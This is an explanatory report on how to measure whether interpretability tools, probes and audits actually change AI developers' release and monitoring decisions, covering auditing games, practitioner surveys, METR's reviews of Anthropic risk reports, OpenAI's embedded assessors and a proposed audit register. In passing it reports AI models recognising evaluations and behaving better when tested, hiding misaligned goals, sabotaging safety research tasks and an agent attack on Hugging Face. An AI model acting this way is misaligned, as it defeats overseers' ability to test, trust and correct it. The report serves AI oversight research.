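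The tools did affect the predictors' answers. When given the tools' descriptions in words, Opus changed its answer on more than a tenth of the questions, usually to say that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

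Karvonen and colleagues also consider the argument that such tools are mainly good for suggesting explanations, which people can check by other means. An earlier paper on the tool that describes activations had presented four cases where the tool revealed the cause of a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because of faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated that paper, and asked for likely causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. An investigator without the tool would therefore probably have thought of the same explanations, but would still have had to find out which guess was right.

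The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only behaviour whose cause shows up when someone edits the prompt, and in those cases an auditor could edit the prompt instead of using the tools. Developers use activations for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. The study also excluded steering, the use of interpretability with the best record in real audits, because changing the model's internals comes too close to running the experiment itself. It is therefore evidence only against reading activations to explain behaviour.

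### From games to real audits

If planted flaws are usually easier to read than natural ones, a tool's failure in a game is more informative than its success. A tool that can't help a competent auditor find a quirk deliberately trained into a model is unlikely to help find a subtler one that arose by accident, while a tool that succeeds may only be picking up traces of the training that planted the quirk. The results for natural behaviour fit this pattern, because the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier games. Failure is less informative about the tool when the auditor is at fault, as with the agent that ignored the clue about programming contests.

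Auditing games also leave out some of what makes real audits hard. In most games, the auditors know that there is something to find. In a real audit, the model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Steering addressed this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the problem generally doesn't arise in games, so steering could be valuable for that purpose even if it provided no uplift in any published game.

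Even a tool that helps auditors find more flaws would seldom change a release decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one release candidate in five has a serious flaw, the tool raises the chance of finding it by 10 percentage points, and the developer changes its plans half the time when auditors report one. The tool would then change 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 1%, of release decisions. For a developer with ten major releases a year, that is about one decision a decade. The lack of a public case where white-box evidence stopped a release is therefore weak evidence against the tools, and an inexpensive tool with this effect might well be worth having.

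Uplift is much easier to measure in monitoring. A developer can run the same million conversations through its system with and without the probe and count the decisions that differ. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it found that a text classifier works better paired with a probe than with another text classifier. That result is more relevant to practice than any of the games because the system does the same job in deployment.

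For audits, a developer could have two teams examine the same release candidate and give white-box tools to only one. Each team would write down its findings and recommendation before talking to the other. Decisions would still change too rarely for a count to be useful, but over a few releases the developer would learn which problems only the white-box team found and how many of its alarms were false.

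## What surveys of adoption can show

A developer's staff usually know more about why they made a decision than they publish in papers or system cards, so surveying them is an obvious way to measure uptake. A survey can also detect influence that leaves no citation, such as a changed view of what models can do. So far, most surveys about interpretability have asked researchers whether they value the work.

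### What language researchers report

Besides counting citations, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in natural language processing between March and June 2024. They advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists. About 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability and analysis, which the survey defined as broadly as their citation study did.

Of the 138 respondents, 133 called the field important. When asked why, 90% chose understanding what models can and can't do, and 50% chose improving models' capabilities. Developing safety mechanisms was also on the list of reasons, but it was not among the four most popular answers, so at most half of the respondents chose it.

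| How interpretability work influences respondents | Work in the field | Work outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people said the field had no influence on their work. People outside the field reported a changed view of models slightly more often than they reported getting research ideas. Answers about a changed view are probably the best available measure of conceptual use, but the survey didn't ask whether anyone had made a different decision as a result.

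Respondents also rated the field's importance to five other areas of research. They rated it highest for bias, where 72% called it very important, and lowest for engineering for large language models, where 31% called it not important. Elsewhere, the survey gave distributed training and unstable optimisation as examples of such engineering, so the low rating is weak evidence about safety work.

Most respondents thought that progress in language processing from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower without interpretability research, but still possible. People who worked in the field, or read many of its papers, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to overrate their own subject. These respondents may know the field's weaknesses better, or outsiders may read only its best papers.

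The main problem with the survey by Mosbach and colleagues is its sample. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents, and the 27 industry researchers were joined by only one industry practitioner who was not a researcher. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are more about influence on research than about industrial use. One respondent also complained that the questions covered whether interpretability was useful, when it might still be a worse use of limited time and money than something else.

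### What practitioners report

Interviews with practitioners give a better idea of how people use these methods at work. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Most were data scientists, in industries such as banking and healthcare, and many of their models were used for tasks like credit scoring. The researchers started with their acquaintances, asked them to suggest others, and chose people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain models to colleagues, so the study can't show how common such work is.

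The interviewees used interpretability at every stage, from choosing a model's inputs to finding out why it had failed in use. They often used it to win other people's trust. A data engineer at a bank, for example, described having to convince a risk officer that a model was needed and would not be biased. Many had tried LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, but were generally uneasy about relying on them. One found that LIME gave very different results on each run, yet would still count as a user in a survey that only recorded whether people had used it.

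Self-reported expertise is also a poor guide. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. They had different tasks but nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. After testing early designs with seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), which observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular tools, found that data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the results too much.

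The most recent survey covers explainable AI, a broader field that includes interpretability. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, began with 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. About 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding a model's errors, but only 11% included a study with human users. When the researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them.

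In one survey, 34 people who had used methods for explaining existing models described a recent project. Of these, 24 worked in universities and six in industry. Only four had used mechanistic interpretability, while 24 had used methods like LIME and SHAP. They most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues is weak evidence for their claim that explanations rarely influence real workflows. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the explanation method had helped at least moderately, and only one said it hadn't helped at all. The researchers warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. Satisfied users may also be wrong, since 15 respondents didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and at least seven of them must have been among the 26.

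The paper also changes how it describes one result. Thirteen people ticked a box saying they had "encountered challenges" fitting a method into their workflow. The paper later says they "could not integrate" explanations, but some of them may have succeeded despite the challenges.

### Asking the developers

No published survey appears to have asked safety staff at AI developers whether an interpretability finding changed a decision. The closest is probably the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the questionnaire, though some skipped questions.

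One survey question asks companies to describe their technical safety teams and gives mechanistic interpretability as an example of what a team might study. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned interpretability in their answers. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank, so a count based on the answers would miss Nanda's team, one of the best known in the field. Even a complete count of teams wouldn't show whether anyone uses their findings.

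In its answer about internal deployment, OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to monitor the full conversations of its coding agents. The answer doesn't mention activation probes, although OpenAI's account in October put probes at the lowest layer of its internal monitoring. The company may have added them after completing the questionnaire, or may not have thought them worth mentioning. Anyone who wants to count probes should ask about them by name.

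The five developers that responded also received the five highest overall grades. Responding counts slightly towards the grade, and Z.ai scored only just above Alibaba Cloud, which didn't respond. Even so, developers that answer questions about safety probably differ from those that don't.

### Hearing of a method, using it and keeping it

Health researchers often need to know whether clinics have taken up a new treatment, and they divide this into several questions. In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight "implementation outcomes", which *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) defines and reviews. Three of these are whether a treatment suits the setting, whether it is feasible there, and what it costs to introduce. The other five are especially useful here.

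| What to measure | Meaning in health research | Possible question about a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (not one of the eight) | Staff have heard of the treatment | Had you heard of this probe before today? |
| Acceptability | Staff find it satisfactory | Do you think it is a good way to detect deception? |
| Adoption | Staff intend, decide or begin to use it | Has your team run it on a release candidate? |
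| Fidelity | Staff use it as its designers intended | Did you test its threshold on this model first? |
| Penetration | The share of eligible patients who receive it | On how many of last year's releases did you run it? |
| Sustainability | It stays in use | Did you run it on the next model too? |

Acceptability is a matter of opinion, while adoption, fidelity and penetration describe what people do. The 133 researchers who called interpretability important and the 26 who said that explanations had helped were all giving opinions. Health researchers also tend to measure opinion. Of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, 52.1% measured acceptability, while 16.0% measured penetration and 15.8% measured sustainability. Their definition of adoption also includes intending to use something, so a survey of developers should ask separately about plans and actual use.

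RE-AIM, another widely used framework, is named after its five measures: reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. In *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (2019), Glasgow, Harden and colleagues stress that an adoption figure needs a denominator and some evidence that the adopters are typical. In one of their examples, 39% of third-grade classrooms in a US state's public schools took up a nutrition programme, but the study didn't report whether the participating schools were similar to the others.

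Maintenance means that a practice continues for at least six months, a period Glasgow and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. They describe a computer tool for giving lifestyle advice in clinics. Clinics with training and support did better with it at first, but much of this advantage faded over 24 months. For an AI developer, the next major release would be a better time to check than six months, because Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026.

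Neither framework measures whether a decision changed. This hardly matters in medicine, because a nurse who gives a new treatment has already changed the patient's care. But a developer can run a probe and ignore the scores, so a survey about interpretability also needs a question about whether the results changed a decision.

### How a few large developers distort the result

Most surveys are designed on the assumption that no single employer affects the results much, which is not true of frontier AI. Suppose that two of nine developers use a certain probe, and that everyone who answers the survey answers correctly. If staff at developer A are much more likely to respond than staff elsewhere, the results will overrepresent A's practices.

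| Developer | Safety staff | Uses the probe | Staff who answer | Answers of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| B | 100 | No | 10 | 0 |
| C | 80 | No | 8 | 0 |
| Six small developers | 10 each | One of the six | 2 each | 2 |
| Total | 360 | 2 of 9 | 90 | 62 |

The survey finds an adoption rate of 69%, but only 22% of developers use the probe, and they employ 36% of the safety staff. The usual margin of error for 90 answers would be about 10 percentage points, but that assumes the answers are independent, and 60 of them are about the same fact, whether developer A uses the probe. If developer A stopped using it, the survey's figure would fall from 69% to 2%.

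Researchers could correct for the uneven response by counting each answer from A twice, each answer from B or C ten times, and each answer from a small developer five times. This would give the right figure for staff, 36%. They would also have to decide whether to measure the percentage of staff, of developers or of conversations with users, since a probe at one large company might cover half the world's traffic.

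Weighting can't help when a developer doesn't respond. Suppose the Future of Life Institute had asked whether developers routinely use probes. Judging by their public accounts, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all have said yes. If the other two respondents, Meta and Z.ai, had said no, 60% of respondents would have reported routine use. But because four of the nine developers didn't respond, the true rate for all nine could have been anywhere from 33% to 78%.

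### Designing the missing survey

There are few enough people to survey that researchers could try to reach everyone instead of drawing a sample. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, and Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) suggests that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But small teams make anonymity difficult. Mosbach and colleagues protected their respondents by not reporting results for any group smaller than ten, a rule that might exclude a whole interpretability team's results. Developers' confidentiality requirements could also prevent some staff from answering.

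A survey of adoption should include the people who receive interpretability results as well as those who produce them. An interpretability researcher may know that a result went into a report but not whether anyone took it into account. The people who write an audit's conclusions, approve a release or run a monitoring system are more likely to know.

Researchers should choose one decision at each company and ask every respondent there about it. They could list each developer's major releases over the past year and pick one at random, for example the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people to describe a project that had used an explanation method, so every answer involved one. Choosing releases at random would also include decisions in which interpretability played no part, which researchers must count to calculate an adoption rate.

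To find out what would have happened without interpretability findings, the survey should begin without mentioning interpretability. It could ask which options the company seriously considered, what the respondent recommended, and what evidence was available at the time. It could then list the main kinds of evidence, such as behavioural tests, written reasoning, reports from outside testers and white-box results, and ask what the respondent would have recommended without each one: the same release, more testing, stronger safeguards, a delay or cancellation. The answers would allow interpretability to be compared with the alternatives, as the respondent who complained to Mosbach and colleagues wanted. The list could also include a test that the company never ran, to show how readily respondents credit evidence just because it is listed.

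People's memories of a decision shift to fit the outcome, so it would be better to ask some questions in advance. Before and after seeing the white-box results, each person could write down the probability that they would recommend releasing the model on schedule. If the figure rises from 70% to 90%, the results affected that person's judgment even though the release went ahead as planned. This would capture the effect of reassuring results, which case studies tend to miss.

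Repeating the survey would show whether teams keep using a method. The protocol for a school health trial, *A cluster randomised controlled trial of an intervention to increase the implementation of school physical activity policies and guidelines*, describes surveying principals at the start and at follow-up about how far they have progressed in adopting a policy. Principals in the control schools answer the same question as those in the schools that receive help, because some schools would have adopted the policy anyway. There are too few AI developers for a convincing trial of this kind, but one company could put the same questions to audit teams with and without white-box tools.

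Someone with access to the developers' records should check a random selection of answers, including some from respondents who said that interpretability made no difference. Suppose 30 of 100 respondents say that a white-box result changed their recommendation and 70 say it didn't. A reviewer checks ten answers from each group against draft recommendations and meeting minutes. The records support six of the ten "yes" answers and contradict one of the ten "no" answers. The corrected estimate is 60% of 30 plus 10% of 70, or 25 people. Without that one contradiction, the estimate would be 18, so it would be worth checking more than ten "no" answers.

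These checks work only if the records exist. Logs can show when a probe ran on a model, but the developer would also need to keep a dated draft of its recommendation from before the white-box results arrived.

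## What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

A dated draft recommendation would be in the developer's own files, and outsiders would see it only if the developer let them. Developers also wrote most of the system cards, risk reports and papers that describe uptake, and chose what to include.

### What companies leave out

Selective reporting can make a method look much more useful than it is. Suppose a developer tries white-box tools on 30 questions and the tools help with six. Its staff write up five of the six successes but only four of the 24 failures, because uninformative tests are dull to write and read about. Anyone relying on these write-ups would find that the tools helped in five of nine cases (56%), when they actually helped in six of 30 (20%).

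Companies publish some failures. DeepMind reported poor results with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic stated that it made no changes to training in response to one white-box finding. But outsiders can't tell how many similar cases companies haven't published.

Developers may keep successes secret as well as failures, since a probe that catches cyberattacks is more useful if attackers don't know about it. So the public record could be biased in either direction. Failures are probably missing more often, though this is a guess.

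Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic has published far more about its models' internals than its main rivals have, so it would rank far ahead in a count of white-box tests in system cards. Anthropic may use interpretability far more than anyone else, but the count would be the same if every developer ran these tests and only Anthropic wrote about them.

A published analysis may also be a case of symbolic use, with the real decision resting on evidence that never appears in print.

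### Reviews of risk reports and system cards

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one review shows how much a published argument can differ from what a company knows. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". Anthropic followed up with the five people who had at first given more worrying answers. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the response as a no.

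In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had been using the model without any reports of it automating a key field. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found more informative. The survey did not concern interpretability, but a report on a white-box audit could also give the most space to evidence that persuaded no one.

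METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with interpretability more directly. Anthropic had said that its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it listed interpretability as one of four sources for this, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing. METR accepted that claim but was uncertain about the more important claim that the model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

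METR rated the four sources together, so its verdict doesn't show what interpretability added. A reviewer with the same access could rate the claim twice, with and without the interpretability evidence. METR also complained that Anthropic didn't say even roughly how much misbehaviour would have counted against its conclusion.

The review process produced the kind of before-and-after record that is missing for interpretability. METR reviewed the February 11 version of the report and the version Anthropic revised on March 3, and published both reviews. In the second, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can see what Anthropic changed after METR objected, but some of the correspondence stayed private. In it, Anthropic told METR that one experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made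 METR slightly less worried about sabotage but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

Anthropic could have vetoed either of these reviews. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review.

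In a later project, METR saw much more evidence but could publish less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still give its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same project, METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers therefore know about the disagreement but can't fully judge it.

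Reviewers without special access can check a company's documents against each other. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. White-box results are even harder to reproduce because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations.

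The researchers also thought Anthropic had put a bad result under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, so the complaint was about emphasis. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and said Anthropic disclosed more than either did about how its models compared with competitors'. Because publishing more gives critics more to work with, other companies have a reason to publish less.

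### Assessors inside OpenAI

People who work inside a company can check much more than its documents. In September 2026, after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators in. Sam Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research (which tests whether models covertly work against their developers) and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

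The case for embedding evaluators is that some problems arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the four organisations' different tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with quotations from OpenAI.

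| Assessor | Question | Material it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models subvert their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What do model internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
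| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |

OpenAI may ask the assessors at Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what they publish, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

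Transluce's terms are similar, with one more restriction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can't publish results about such models. The staff can send their unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce isn't taking payment for the six-week pilot, and it will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

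Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point, saying its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

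None of the four is assigned to find out whether interpretability changes OpenAI's decisions, but some of them could learn a good deal about it. Apollo could pick 20 entries from the records of training interventions and ask what prompted each one. Learning, for example, that a probe first flagged the problem in three cases and monitors that read text did so in the other 17 would be better evidence than anything in a system card. METR could do the same with the monitoring records for its training run. Transluce could check how often the safety case documents rely on white-box results.

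The lack of Slack access matters more for this purpose than for most others. To find out what a team would have done without a white-box result, an assessor needs to know what its members thought just before the result came in, and they are more likely to have written that in a chat message than in a formal document.

Goodfire's position is unusual because its work could become an example of uptake. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use the findings to improve safety, an arrangement that Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* adds that Altman spoke to the company several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. These talks suggest that OpenAI wanted interpretability to help explain a real incident. They also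 give Goodfire commercial reasons to report that the help was useful, so someone else should judge whether it was.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for security flaws, and it could also show which findings led to action if assessors recorded what OpenAI fixed in that period. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier AI, so outside evaluators have the same problem as interpretability researchers.

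### What the rules require

These assessments are voluntary, and OpenAI could end them. The main legal duties come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI aims to comply with both laws through its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The California law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The framework must cover how the developer reviews these assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and some other information, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

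The European code comes closer to requiring developers to disclose what influenced their decisions. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. In a report on each model, they justify accepting its risks and describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether outside input informed the decision. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

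Neither set of rules appears to require a developer to say how its own analysis of a model's internals affected a decision. A developer could probably comply by listing interpretability among its methods and stating that the combined evidence supported release, much as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. The AI Office could ask for more detail, but outsiders might never see the answer.

Internal use is another weak point. In the best-documented case of interpretability informing a decision, Anthropic was deciding whether its staff could use Mythos Preview more widely before any release. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's legal compliance framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

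### A register for audits

Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, because companies published the results they liked. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials of antidepressants that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator considered 38 positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals had published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and had not published the remaining 22. In total, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared to show that the drug worked.

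Turner's team could count the missing trials only because companies had told the regulator about them beforehand. Leading medical journals have required public registration since 2005, and US law requires many trials to report their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met that deadline, a figure nobody could have calculated without a register.

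AI developers could keep a similar record for each major audit. The example below is for the imagined developer whose probe detects false claims about passing tests.

| Entry | When staff write it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools planned | Before the audit | The probe; steering to suppress evaluation awareness; descriptions of activations in 500 transcripts |
| Result that would change the plan | Before the audit | A probe score more than double the previous model's |
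| Decision without these tools | After the behavioural tests, before anyone sees the white-box results | Release on schedule (80% confident) |
| Tools run | After the audit | The probe and steering; no time for the descriptions |
| Result | After the audit | Probe score five times as high; steering made no difference |
| Decision | When leaders make it | Two-week delay for retraining |

The third entry is the most valuable because it would show whether the white-box results changed anyone's judgement, as before-and-after probabilities collected in a survey could.

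Together, the first and fourth entries would show which tools staff meant to use but didn't. Published system cards seldom include this information, which matters because a tool that auditors drop whenever they are short of time isn't really part of their routine.

Parts of such a register already exist. In September 2026, OpenAI began a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, starting with six reports. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the scheme, which covers behaviour worth reporting, whereas a register would also include audits in which nothing happened. Standards for company reporting also offer some guidance. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend disclosing whatever could reasonably affect a reader's decisions, in a standard format that allows comparison over time. Such a format would have made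 Anthropic's steering tests easier to compare from one card to the next.

### The case against a register

Staff would have to fill in the record when they have the least time. Before Anthropic allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview, its staff had 24 hours for about a dozen assessments. Six entries for each would have meant writing about 70 entries that day, and staff might reasonably have preferred to run another test. A developer could reduce the work by writing one record for the whole audit, and only for major releases and new internal deployments.

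A detailed plan could also make audits worse. Researchers fix a drug trial's question in advance, but a good auditor follows up surprises. Auditors would need to be able to add tools to the record halfway through, marked as additions, or they might ignore promising leads to avoid explaining why they departed from the plan.

A more serious objection is that a public list of probes would help attackers, and future models might learn from it how developers test them. The register could publish only the number of tools planned, run and abandoned, and whether the recommendation changed, while a regulator or embedded assessor kept the rest. METR's list of redacted evidence suggests that this can partly work, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

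The hardest problem is dishonest or careless answers. Staff who know a court might read the record have a reason to write "more testing recommended" every time. An interpretability team that wants more funding could lower its first estimate so that its results seem to have made a difference. If the law required a record, developers might plan to use only the tools they were sure to run. Journals could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but nobody has similar power over a developer that wants to release a model.

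A smaller version would avoid many of these difficulties. Before seeing the white-box results, the person who writes an audit's conclusions could send an embedded assessor one sentence stating what they would recommend and how confident they are. This would take a few minutes and reveal nothing about the tools. The writer could still be dishonest, but the assessor would be on site and could ask the rest of the team whether they remembered it the same way.
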